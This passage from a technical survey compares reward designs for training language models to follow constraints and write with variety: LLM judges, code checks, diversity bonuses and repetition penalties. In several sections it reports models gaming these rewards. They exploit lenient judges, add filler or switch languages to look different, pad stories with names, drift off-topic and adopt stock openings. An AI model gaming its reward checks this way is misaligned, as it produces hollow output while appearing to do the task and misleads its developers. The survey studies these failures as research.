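One printed example shows that a mixed reward can still produce formulaic prose. A doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the exact opening and closing sentences. The model trained on the writing reward alone wrote a warm letter but left out the opening sentence. The model trained with linear weighting included both sentences, but Liao and colleagues call the text between them overly formulaic.

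### Language models as judges of quality

Training a preference reward model like Liao and colleagues' takes many human comparisons. Prompting an existing language model to rate answers takes none. Yoon and colleagues tested this alternative against CALIF, giving each answer the reward

$$r_{\text{judge}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\,r > 0 \text{ and } s > \tau\,],$$

where $r$ is the share of constraints met and $s$ is the judge's rating. The threshold τ is that judge's average rating over the training data. In one version the judge was the model's own starting checkpoint, and in the other it was the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

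The bonus follows the gated design of Pyatkin and colleagues but carries much less weight. If α is 0.1, as in Yoon and colleagues' main experiments, meeting one more constraint out of five is worth twice as much as the quality bonus. Like CALIF's bonus, the bonus still matters in groups where every output meets the same number of constraints.

| Model and reward | IFBench checker score | LLM-judged quality | ComplexBench usefulness and accuracy |
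|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 58.60 |
| Tulu 3 8B, self-judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 57.69 |
| Tulu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 55.73 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 | 63.16 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, self-judge | 39.33 | 5.23 | 61.90 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 | 62.94 |

CALIF had the highest checker score on both models, and training with the larger judge produced the highest quality ratings. The quality comparison favours training with a judge, however, because Yoon and colleagues used the same rating prompt for training and testing. A model trained with a judge learns to write answers that score well on the prompt's criteria, such as depth and creativity. The testing judge was a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the trained models had no chance to learn its particular biases.

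ComplexBench provides a check that does not use the training prompt. On the Tulu model, CALIF recovered 0.97 of the usefulness and factual accuracy lost under the rule-based reward, the self-judge 0.87 and the larger judge 0.64. The larger judge came first on the training prompt but last on ComplexBench. It may have taught the model to write answers that only look thorough, although a two-point difference on one model is limited evidence.

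Across IFBench and the three benchmarks with written rubrics, CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tulu and 7 of 11 for Qwen. Tulu trained with the larger judge scored lower than before training on six of the nine rubric measures. Its IFBench gain was probably small, between one and two points if it started near the 25.5 that Pyatkin and colleagues measured for the same checkpoint.

The judges also use more computing resources during training than CALIF does. They must generate a rating for each answer, and the larger judge keeps another 30 billion parameters in memory.

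IFDecorator, the source of the "<<title>>" example, uses a language model alongside the checker to assess answers. Yoon and colleagues describe this addition as an intent check, which gives feedback on whether an answer fulfils the instruction. Such a check should reject an empty placeholder or a bare list of words. But if it only returns a pass or a fail, it can't favour a good answer over an adequate one, and it would pass a stock answer whenever that answer addressed the request.

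### Checking meaning as well as form

A language model can also check "soft" constraints, such as a formal tone, that a short program cannot. Constraints that a program can check are called "hard". *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used code to check hard constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else. Each part returns 0 or 1, and the reward is their average. This reward is not gated, because an answer that satisfies every soft constraint but misses a word count still earns 0.5.

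They first compared ways of checking responses, using a set of response pairs in which one response follows the instruction better. This set is called IFBench but is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name used elsewhere. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code combined with QwQ picked the better response in 61.3% of pairs, compared with 31.5% for QwQ alone. When it broke only soft constraints, code alone picked the better response in 13.2% of pairs and QwQ in 48.1%.

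Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that checks constraints in RLMR, scored only 19.7% on hard constraints. This may help explain why training on RLMR's verifier alone did not raise the IFEval score. But in RLMR, the model works through a checklist, which could make it more accurate than it was in this test.

Peng and colleagues then trained the Tulu 3 model from before its DPO stage with several versions of the reward.

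| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| QwQ for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| VerIF (code and QwQ) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |

Multi-IF extends IFEval-style instructions over several turns of conversation, and CFBench includes many soft constraints. In VerIF, adding the learned check to the code-only reward raised the IFEval gain from 6.3 points to 16.1, or about 2.6 times as much. None of the other mixtures increased the gain by nearly as large a factor. One likely reason is that about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, and the code-only reward did not check them.

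The full VerIF method raised the same model's AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. By contrast, Pyatkin and colleagues found a fall from 33.5 to 21.3 under a rule-based reward, but they started with a model that had already had preference training. A model without that training has much more room to improve on general requests, and might have improved with code checks alone. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval under VerIF. Because the code-only run has no AlpacaEval score, these results don't show how much quality the learned check recovered.

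### Are hard constraints enough?

In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion using the same training dataset. They trained four models on prompts with only hard constraints, on prompts with only soft constraints, and on the full mixture. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the soft constraints. They claim in the abstract that hard-only training consistently beats the mixture, but the average scores for the two across five benchmarks are very close.

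| Starting model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Hard-only training beat soft-only training on all four models, but it beat the mixture on only two. The gap between hard-only training and the mixture never exceeded 0.6 points. On CFBench, hard-only training lost to the mixture on two models and tied on two. These results support the narrower claim that hard constraints alone can match the mixture's average with less than a quarter of the training data and without a judge.

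The prompts probably explain much of why the code-only reward did so badly for Peng and colleagues. Their code-only run kept the soft constraints in the prompts but gave no reward for following them, so the model could ignore them without losing reward. Its CFBench score fell from 63 to 59. Zeng and colleagues' hard-only prompts contained no soft constraints to ignore. If this explanation is right, the damage came from instructions that the reward left out, and the reward in IF-RLVR also leaves out the request itself.

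Zeng and colleagues blame the weakness of soft-constraint training on judges that miss violations. They compared the judges' verdicts with labels from human experts. Qwen3-32B caught only 20.9% of the responses that broke a soft constraint when it judged all of a prompt's constraints together, and 54.7% when it judged them one at a time. QwQ-32B, the judge in VerIF, caught 33.1% and 57.5%, respectively. VerIF has QwQ judge all the soft constraints together, the less accurate method, to save time. Code caught 81.2% of the responses that broke a hard constraint.

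If a judge passes most violations, training does little to discourage them. The model trained only on soft constraints earned training rewards about 4% higher than the model trained only on hard constraints, but scored about 2% lower on the tests. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting the judge. That is plausible, but soft constraints may also be easier to satisfy, which would raise the training reward without any exploitation.

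They also tested the effect of missed violations by randomly replacing some of the checker's verdicts with a pass during hard-only training. Replacing up to 10% did no harm, but performance generally declined at higher rates. Random errors are probably less harmful than a judge's errors, because a model can't learn to exploit errors that are unrelated to what it writes.

The paper's best results come from its final method, which still uses the judge but relies on it less. The method removes prompts whose constraints the model never satisfies in a trial run, and it allows at most one soft constraint in each remaining prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average to 64.79, which is 6.9 points above hard-only training and 7.5 above the original mixture.

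### Compliance benchmarks and the quality of prose

None of the five benchmarks behind these averages measures how well an answer is written. IFEval, Multi-IF and IFBench use programs to check constraints, so "config" can get a full score on them. FollowBench and CFBench also cover style and content, which makes an empty answer more likely to fail, but they still only measure whether the answer meets the listed constraints. An essay could meet every constraint and be as dull and formulaic as the letter in the RLMR example.

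Zeng and colleagues used WritingBench only to compare their final method with the starting models and one other published model. Scores rose from 5.9 to 6.0 for the 7B model and from 6.1 to 6.4 for the 32B model, so the final method did not harm writing by this measure. They report no WritingBench scores for hard-only training or the original mixture, so the results don't show whether a learned check protects writing quality.

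Their table of general abilities also makes rule-based training look more destructive than the evidence supports. It shows IF-RLVR lowering a Qwen2.5-7B model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 92.1 to 15.3. The 15.3 comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who applied the method to a base model with no earlier post-training and attribute its low scores to this. On the Tulu model, which had already been post-trained, the same method lowered GSM8K only from 84.3 to 83.2, but AlpacaEval fell by 12.2 points.

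A judge that misses broken constraints may still recognise poor writing, because counting words and noticing an empty answer are different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol easily marked down "config", and the judges in Yoon and colleagues' experiments only had to decide whether an answer was better than average. The low detection rates are a good reason to leave counting to code, but they are weaker evidence against a learned quality score. The main risk of such a score is that it rewards length or a stock opening as if it were good writing.

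## Experiments that reward variety

A quality score rates each answer separately, so a stock opening scores the same on its hundredth use as on its first. A diversity bonus adds reward for outputs that differ from one another. Its designers must choose how to measure difference and which outputs to compare.

### Measuring how different an output is

The measure that takes the least compute is word overlap. It splits each output into short word sequences (n-grams) and calculates the share that occurs in no other output. A paraphrase scores well even if it adds nothing new.

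Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. A network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two outputs is often $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This distance ranges from 0 for vectors in the same direction to 1 for vectors in opposite directions.

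A third approach sorts outputs into classes with the same meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to decide whether two outputs say essentially the same thing. Their method, DARLING, uses it to partition each group of $G$ outputs to a prompt. If output $i$ has quality $q_i$ and belongs to a class with $c_i$ members, its reward is

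$$r_i = q_i \times \frac{G - c_i}{G - 1}.$$

Each output's fraction is the share of the other outputs that differ from it. In the paper's illustration, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". The quality scores below are invented.

| Joke | Quality | Class size | Diversity | Reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage from DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
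| A: "bug" pun | 0.9 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.225 | +0.067 |
| B: another "bug" pun | 0.8 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.53 | +0.125 | 0 |
| C: a different joke | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.025 | +0.167 |
| D: hardly a joke | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.375 | −0.233 |

The advantages here are rewards minus the group's mean, because DARLING leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Joke C now gets the strongest reinforcement. Joke D is just as unusual, but its low quality still makes it less likely. The multiplication only works this way when quality scores are positive. If a scorer gave two bad jokes −2 each, the unusual one would end up with a lower reward than the copied one.

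*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards novelty relative to what the model wrote earlier in training, whereas most diversity bonuses compare responses to the same prompt with each other. A small network predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the token it chooses. The bonus is the prediction error, and the model receives it only when it chooses a token other than its most probable one. The small network keeps learning, so the bonus for a particular choice shrinks as the model repeats it.

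### Variety among answers that pass a check

In the experiment closest to this report's subject, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite worked solutions to mathematics problems, then used the rewrites to train the same kind of model. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, they argue that rewriting with a few fixed prompts produces templated solutions in a single format, and they added a diversity bonus to prevent this.

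A rewrite passes if a program finds the right final answer and a language model judge then accepts the reasoning. With $v = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is

$$r = v\,(1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}),$$

where the two λs are weights. The term $r_{\text{dist}}$ is higher for rewrites that the starting model finds more probable given the question alone, which resembles CALIF's likelihood score. The diversity term considers only the set $S$ of passing rewrites. If $D(S)$ is the average embedding distance between pairs in the set, rewrite $k$ earns its marginal contribution,

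$$r_{\text{div}}^{(k)} = \max\bigl(0,\; D(S) - D(S \text{ without } k)\bigr).$$

Suppose three rewrites pass, two of them are identical, and the third is 0.3 away from both. The average distance is 0.2. Removing the third rewrite would lower the average to 0, so that rewrite gets a bonus of 0.2. Removing one of the identical rewrites would raise the average to 0.3, so neither of them gets a bonus. If all three rewrites were 0.3 apart, removing one would leave the average unchanged, and none would get a bonus. The formula therefore rewards a rewrite for standing out from its group, but gives no bonus when all the rewrites are equally far apart.

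Wang and colleagues tested the parts of this reward on Llama 3.2 3B. The last two columns give average benchmark scores for models trained on the resulting rewrites.

| Reward for the rewriting model | Rewrites that passed (%) | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 78.25 | 20.07 | 39.23 |
| With likelihood | 75.34 | 20.18 | 40.93 |
| With diversity | 74.58 | 20.73 | 39.37 |
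| With both | 74.96 | 21.12 | 43.17 |

Adding the diversity bonus to the version with likelihood lowered the pass rate by only 0.38 points and improved both benchmark averages. Without reinforcement learning, the same model passed 66.33% of the time with a fixed rewriting prompt. Relative to that baseline, the full reward kept 72% of the gain in pass rate, and the version without the diversity bonus kept 76%. These shares are rough because the prompts may have differed and the pass rate includes the judge's verdicts.

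The better benchmark scores suggest that the varied rewrites were more useful as training data. The scores are only indirect evidence about templates, because the comparison doesn't measure how much the rewrites resembled one another or how well they read.

Li and colleagues ran a purer test of variety under a rule-based reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with a program scoring each final answer as 1 or 0. A separate classifier, trained on labels from a language model, identified equivalent solutions. The table shows averages over four sets of competition problems.

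| Reward | Correct on a single attempt (%) | At least one correct in 128 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.32 | 50.17 |
| Rule-based | 23.40 | 53.42 |
| Rule-based × word-sequence diversity | 22.49 | 54.46 |
| Rule-based × DARLING's partition | 26.91 | 61.04 |

DARLING achieved 1.39 times the checker gain, while the bonus for unusual word sequences achieved 0.90 times. On a 14B model, DARLING beat the rule-based reward by 1.90 points with one attempt and 10.16 points with 128. A diversity bonus can therefore increase the checker gain. Here, that is probably because trying different methods uncovers correct solutions the model would otherwise rarely write.

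Meeting a word count gives a model less to discover. Suppose DARLING's partition were applied to four passing answers to the Tang dynasty prompt: three essays that the classifier labels equivalent and one bare word list. Each essay would have a diversity of 1/3 and the list a diversity of 1. The checker gives all four the same score, so the update would make the list more likely and the essays less likely. With three lists and one essay, it would do the reverse. When only a checker measures quality, the bonus favours whichever kind of passing answer is rare, which could well be the template at the start of training.

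### Variety under a learned quality score

Most diversity experiments measure quality with a preference reward model. Li and colleagues used one to train Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 ordinary chat requests. They measured quality with AlpacaEval and variety with NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.92 | 5.28 |
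| Quality | 48.74 | 2.08 |
| Quality, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.57 | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.15 | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone raised LLM-judged quality but cut variety by more than half. DARLING restored all of the lost variety. A 70B model followed the same pattern, with the number of distinct answers falling from 2.95 to 2.31 under the quality reward but rising to 4.26 under DARLING.

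DARLING scored 6.4 points higher on AlpacaEval than ordinary quality training, but 3.8 of those points came from removing the division by the standard deviation. On the creative writing prompts in ArenaHard, another test with a language model judge, that change alone raised the score from 61.1 to 68.1, close to DARLING's 68.8. Without the diversity factor, the change had little effect on variety.

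The test of variety favours DARLING, because NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same human labels as DARLING's own classifier. EQ-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged creative writing, gives more independent support. DARLING did best there on the criteria for originality and avoiding clichés.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which assigns a different role to each output in a group of six. The system prompt identifies each role only by number ("You are role 1", "You are role 2"), so the model has to learn how the roles should differ. Without a role, the model gives an ordinary single answer.

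The bonus for each answer is its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, so two identical answers both earn zero. Only answers above a quality threshold can receive it. To set the threshold, a reward model scores five answers from the starting model to the same prompt. If $s_{\min}$, $\bar{s}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest of these scores, the threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}).$$

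In an invented example with scores from 2 to 6, an average of 4 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 3, so an answer scoring somewhat below the starting model's average could still earn the bonus. The reward also includes a quality term and penalties for answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted.

The paper compares MoDA with retrained versions of DARLING on Qwen3-8B, which answered without written reasoning. Variety is the average embedding distance over four sets of open-ended prompts, with distance defined here as $1-\cos$, without the division by 2.

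| Qwen3-8B | Variety | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.164 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| DARLING, original type of prompts | 0.229 | 62.7 | 73.0 |
| DARLING, MoDA's prompts | 0.312 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

MoDA increased variety most and left the IFEval score about the same. DARLING did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, and on MoDA's prompts its IFEval score fell by a third. A rival team retrained DARLING and may not have gotten its best performance, but the drop suggests that a diversity bonus can make a model worse at following instructions when training doesn't check constraints.

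MoDA's gain in accuracy is weak evidence of better prose, because two multiple-choice tests account for 8.7 of the 10.3 points. The paper still uses this accuracy as its only measure of quality for Infinite-Chat, the set of open-ended requests behind its main result. NoveltyBench's quality score, which rates the varied answers themselves, rose from 4.58 to 5.47 in this setting.

The curiosity bonus had a smaller effect. Sun and colleagues added it to ordinary training with a preference reward model and a KL penalty, and tested it on summaries of online posts. Across four models, it recovered 8% to 51% of the variety in wording that ordinary training had removed, but only 6% to 18% of the variety in meaning, as measured by embeddings. Scores from the reward model stayed the same or rose slightly. But the summarizers were trained against that same reward model, so they might have learned faults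 that its scores don't reflect.

### Stories with different genres, tones and names

Embeddings reduce every kind of difference to a single distance. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward differences that a reader could name. A language model judge labels each story with one of nine genres, three styles and three tones, and lists the names of its characters and places. (Its labels for genre, style and tone matched people's about as often as people's matched one another's.)

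For genre, style and tone, the bonus is highest when the ten stories in a group are spread evenly over the categories. Ten stories can't divide equally among three tones, so the ideal counts are 3, 3 and 4. If $\xi$ stories share a tone, each of them scores

$$1 - \frac{\min(|\xi - 3|,\, |\xi - 4|)}{6}.$$

If eight stories are somber, one is humorous and one is neutral, each somber story scores 0.33 and the other two each score 0.67. A small correction applies when too many categories have the same count. Names have no fixed list of categories, so the score for names depends on how many of the other stories contain each name.

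Stories receive the bonus only if they meet at least two of three conditions: they follow the prompt, have a proper ending, and contain no remarks addressed to the user. Very short, incoherent or highly repetitive stories receive a fixed penalty instead.

Before applying this reward, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the model on 18 million tokens of fiction and restored part of its ability to follow instructions. The table shows the two stages separately. Quality is the average score on the three tests and a coherence test. Category diversity is the average score for genre, style, tone and names.

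| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | Category diversity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| Fiction only | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| Diversity reward only | 0.994 | 0.447 | 0.167 |
| Fiction, then diversity reward | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 |
| Fiction, then reward for embedding distance | 0.959 | 0.486 | 0.230 |
| Stories written by people | – | – | 0.297 |

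The diversity reward achieved much less on its own than after training on the fiction. This fits how GRPO works, since it can reinforce an unusual story only if the model writes one. Embedding distance is the more independent measure because the full method didn't train on it. It rose from 42% to 76% of the distance between stories written by people.

Rewarding embedding distance directly made the stories slightly farther apart by that measure but much less varied in the named categories. The resulting model's score for style fell below the original model's. A developer who wants stories to differ in tone or style apparently has to reward those differences rather than rely on embedding distance to capture them.

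The quality tests catch a story that breaks off halfway, but a complete and coherent story full of clichés would pass all of them.

### How models exploit the bonus

A model can most easily earn a diversity bonus by no longer answering the request, because unrelated texts differ more than several good answers to one question do. *Forty Shades of Blue* shows this by training Qwen3-8B with different rewards. These runs were shorter than the main one, so variety under MoDA is lower than in the main results. Accuracy is measured on answers written with the role labels.

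| Reward | Embedding distance on Infinite-Chat | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.131 | 61.8 |
| Diversity only | 0.993 | 10.7 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 1 | 0.204 | 68.0 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 10 | 0.976 | 5.7 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 100 | 0.970 | 5.4 |
| MoDA (gated, diversity weight 100) | 0.257 | 71.6 |

The plain sum added some variety and did no harm with a weight of 1, but it made the model almost useless with a weight of 10, although the reward still included a quality term. The gated reward worked with a weight of 100 because irrelevant answers received no bonus, however unusual they were.

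The rewriting experiment gives weaker support for gating. When Wang, Liu and colleagues also gave the likelihood and diversity bonuses to failing rewrites, the pass rate fell from 74.96% to 71.58% and the mathematics average from 21.12 to 19.52. For DARLING's chat model, adding the diversity score to the reward produced 5.23 distinct answers, little different from the 5.49 produced by multiplying them. Li and colleagues had put the two scores on the same scale before adding them, which may have prevented diversity from dominating the total.

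Rewarding variety only in correct answers doesn't stop a model from adding irrelevant text to make them look different. When Li and colleagues multiplied the mathematics reward by word-sequence diversity, incorrect solutions still earned nothing, but the model often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. DARLING's classifier reduces this behavior by comparing what the solutions mean.

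MoDA's penalties target the same kind of padding. The penalty for using the wrong language had to be tuned to the model, and for GLM-4-9B the developers had to raise its weight at least a hundredfold. The length penalty starts only after 512 tokens, so it doesn't discourage needless sentences in short answers.

A model can also raise its score by padding a story with new names. The short-story reward gives each name a value equal to the share of the other stories in the group that contain it. If $\bar{g}$ is the average of these values, the score is $(1-\bar{g})^5$. Suppose a story has three names, of which two appear in every story in the group and one is new. The average is 2/3, and the score is 0.004. If the model adds seven more new names, the average drops to 0.2 and the score rises to 0.33, although the story still shares two names with all the others.

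Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found that models did exploit this. The original model used 28 different names per group of ten stories, and training with the formula above raised the number to 62. A penalty for unusual numbers of names reduced it only to 49. They fixed the problem by capping the number of names used in the average at the original model's typical count. With a cap of three, the padded story in the example would score 0.004 again. Under the capped reward, groups had 26 different names, and the number of names repeated between stories fell from 4.7 to 1.5.

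How much a gate protects depends on what it tests, which varies widely across the experiments. Only DARLING's mathematics runs relied entirely on a program for the test.

| Experiment | Source of the quality score or gate | Programmatic checker in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting agent | Final answer, then a language model's judgment of the reasoning | In part |
| DARLING, mathematics | Final answer | Yes |
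| DARLING, chat | Preference reward model | No |
| MoDA | Preference reward model, with separate penalties | No, apart from penalties |
| Short stories | Language model judge and simple rules | In part |
| Curiosity bonus | Preference reward model (no gate) | No |

None of these experiments used IF-RLVR's rewards for keywords and word counts. Applying their results to IF-RLVR requires some care, because a program can reject a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but a keyword check would accept the single word "config" as an explanation of a Python function. A diversity bonus for constrained writing would need a gate that also tests whether the answer responds to the request.

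### Varied answers that are poor or formulaic

A model can score high on diversity and still write very badly. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also trained a model with DDPO, a method that builds diversity into training on preference pairs. Its stories had the greatest embedding distance of any model they compared, at 0.236, but only 1.7% of them were complete. Human readers rated the stories' quality at 1.79 out of 5 on average.

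MoDA produced its most varied answers when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first. The average embedding distance on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909, so two answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09. Stories by different people for one prompt were about 0.59 apart, though the comparison is rough because the embedding models may differ. Answers 0.909 apart may no longer be about the same thing.

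The quality scores strengthen this suspicion. On NoveltyBench, the distance in this setting rose from 0.258 to 0.800 while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. NoveltyBench gives no credit for duplicate answers, so added variety should have raised the quality score. Its reward model must therefore have scored the individual answers considerably lower.

Answers can also differ in content but follow the same structure. *Forty Shades of Blue* shows six answers to a request for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. Before training, the model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, it named six different books, but four had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). Nearly all the answers gave the title and author and then explained why the book was popular.

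DARLING's printed example has a similar weakness. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. The trained model named three different shops in four answers but added a long sales pitch each time, and two of the pitches began by saying the shop specialised in leather goods. A classifier that compares meaning would detect the different shops but could easily miss the shared pitch.

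A stock opening can spread during training even with a diversity bonus. When trained with MoDA, GLM-4-9B began adding unnecessary preambles such as "As a model...". The paper attributes this to its reward model, which favors long answers. Removing the preambles raised the NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 the model scored before training.

All the diversity scores in these experiments compare answers to the same prompt, so they also miss repetition across prompts. A model could learn six frames, one for each role, and use the same six for every request. Each group of answers would look as varied as possible, yet each frame would appear in a sixth of everything the model wrote. MoDA's roles did sometimes develop their own habits. In *RAGEN-2*'s terms, the bonus raises the variety within a prompt, $H(Z \mid X)$, which can be high even when the text hardly depends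 on the prompt.

A bonus for novelty relative to past outputs might discourage such frames, since an opening that the model uses for every request should soon become predictable and stop earning the bonus. Sun and colleagues measured variety only among ten answers to the same prompt, so their results leave this possibility open. Comparing each answer with answers to unrelated prompts would address the problem more directly. Embeddings would work poorly for that comparison because they would mostly reflect the difference in topic. Counting shared word sequences would reveal a repeated opening whatever the topics.

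## Experiments that penalise repeated phrasing

A program can count repeated word sequences as easily as it counts keywords, so a repetition penalty fits readily into a rule-based reward. The standard version deducts

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total } n\text{-grams}}\right)$$

from the reward, where λ sets the size of the deduction. An output in which no n-gram occurs twice loses nothing. An output that repeats one phrase over and over loses almost λ. The table works this out for two invented sentences of eleven words each, using runs of three words (trigrams).

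| Sentence | Trigrams | Unique trigrams | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and peace and war and peace and war and peace | 9 | 4 | 0.56λ |
| The Tang court fought a long war before it made peace | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The bare word list from the Tang dynasty example, "war" eight times and then "peace" ten times, has 16 trigrams, only 4 of them distinct. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers its reward from 1 to 0.25. If the three essays in its group repeat no trigrams, its advantage under GRPO falls from +0.90 to −0.51, so the update now makes the list less likely.

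A small change to the list avoids the deduction. For example, "war one war two war three" and so on contains every required word but never repeats a trigram. Long texts also tend to reuse common phrases such as "one of the", so the deduction gives the model some incentive to write less.

### Repetition across outputs

A larger weakness is that the deduction is calculated separately for each output, so it misses phrases repeated across outputs. Suppose a model answers a thousand different prompts with stories that all begin "Early morning light fell across the quiet town". The opening contains six trigrams, and each occurs once per story, so no story loses any reward for it. If the program pooled the thousand openings before counting, it would find 6,000 trigrams, only 6 of them unique, and the deduction would be 0.999λ.

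Real models repeat themselves in this way. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) counted 102 uses of "eyes never leaving" in one Mistral model's responses to 96 writing prompts. That is about one per prompt, so a count within each story would detect little of this repetition. Reinforcement learning can introduce such repetition. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model for clinical counselling on a preference reward alone, and the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A second model, trained to write stories, came to use the word "galactic" in nearly all of them, whatever the prompt. The standard deduction would not penalise one "Okay" or one "galactic" per output.

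### Checks that demand repetition

A repetition penalty can also conflict with the checker. The flower-shop prompt required the word "interview" at least five times. A penalty based on single words would count four of those five uses as repeats. Counting trigrams mostly avoids this, since the words on either side of "interview" usually change in running prose.

Counting trigrams still penalises required text when the check requires a whole phrase to be repeated. Suppose a prompt has five constraints, and one is that a 100-word poem must use the line "and the river carries us home" four times. The refrain accounts for 12 repeated trigrams out of 98, which lowers the reward by 0.12 at λ = 1. Meeting the constraint adds 0.2 if the reward is the share of constraints met, so the penalty cancels more than half of that gain. A developer could avoid this by leaving required strings out of the count,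 since the checker already has a list of them.

### The cost on mathematics problems

In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) added a repetition penalty to a rule-based reward while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to give shorter solutions. The model earned 1 for a correct final answer, plus a length reward that was positive only if a correct solution was shorter than any it had previously found for that problem. In one run, they subtracted the share of tokens in repeated trigrams from the reward, with a weight of 1.0.

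This share gives a larger penalty than the standard deduction. Every word of "War and peace and war and peace and war and peace" belongs to a repeated trigram, so the deduction would be 1 instead of 0.56. The refrain in the poem would lower the score by 0.24, more than the 0.2 it adds.

| | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.65 | 79.15 | 29.38 | 7,710 |
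| Correctness only | 84.40 | 82.15 | 31.15 | 5,674 |
| Correctness and length | 79.08 | 81.05 | 26.56 | 3,937 |
| Correctness, length and repetition | 73.57 | 73.05 | 17.71 | 3,394 |

Adding the penalty lowered accuracy on the three tests by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 percentage points, leaving the model less accurate on each test than it was before training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest longer n-grams and a smaller weight.

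In their reward formula, a strong repetition penalty can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. They designed the length reward so that a correct solution always earns at least 0.3 and a wrong one at most 0, but the repetition penalty can reverse that order. A correct solution about one and a half times as long as the shortest one so far earns 0.3, which drops to −0.1 if 40% of its tokens belong to repeated trigrams. A short wrong answer with no repetition earns 0, so the update would favour it. Such cases are plausible because mathematical working often copies an expression from one line to the next.

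The size of the loss is uncertain because it comes from one run on one model. When Huang and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 or 0.1, average accuracy fell by about three points, but removing the length reward raised it. They had not expected this, and it may mean that results vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the penalty. They also did not test the penalty without the length reward, and they do not report how much repetition fell or how the solutions read.

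### Finding the phrases a model overuses

To find a phrase that appears once in every story, a program has to compare many outputs with other writing. Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts. For each word, pair of words and trigram $p$, they calculated

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)},$$

the phrase's frequency in the model's text divided by its frequency in human text. The human text for phrases came from Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg's older books. They removed common words such as "a" and "the" from phrases before counting, so "voice barely above a whisper" becomes "voice barely whisper".

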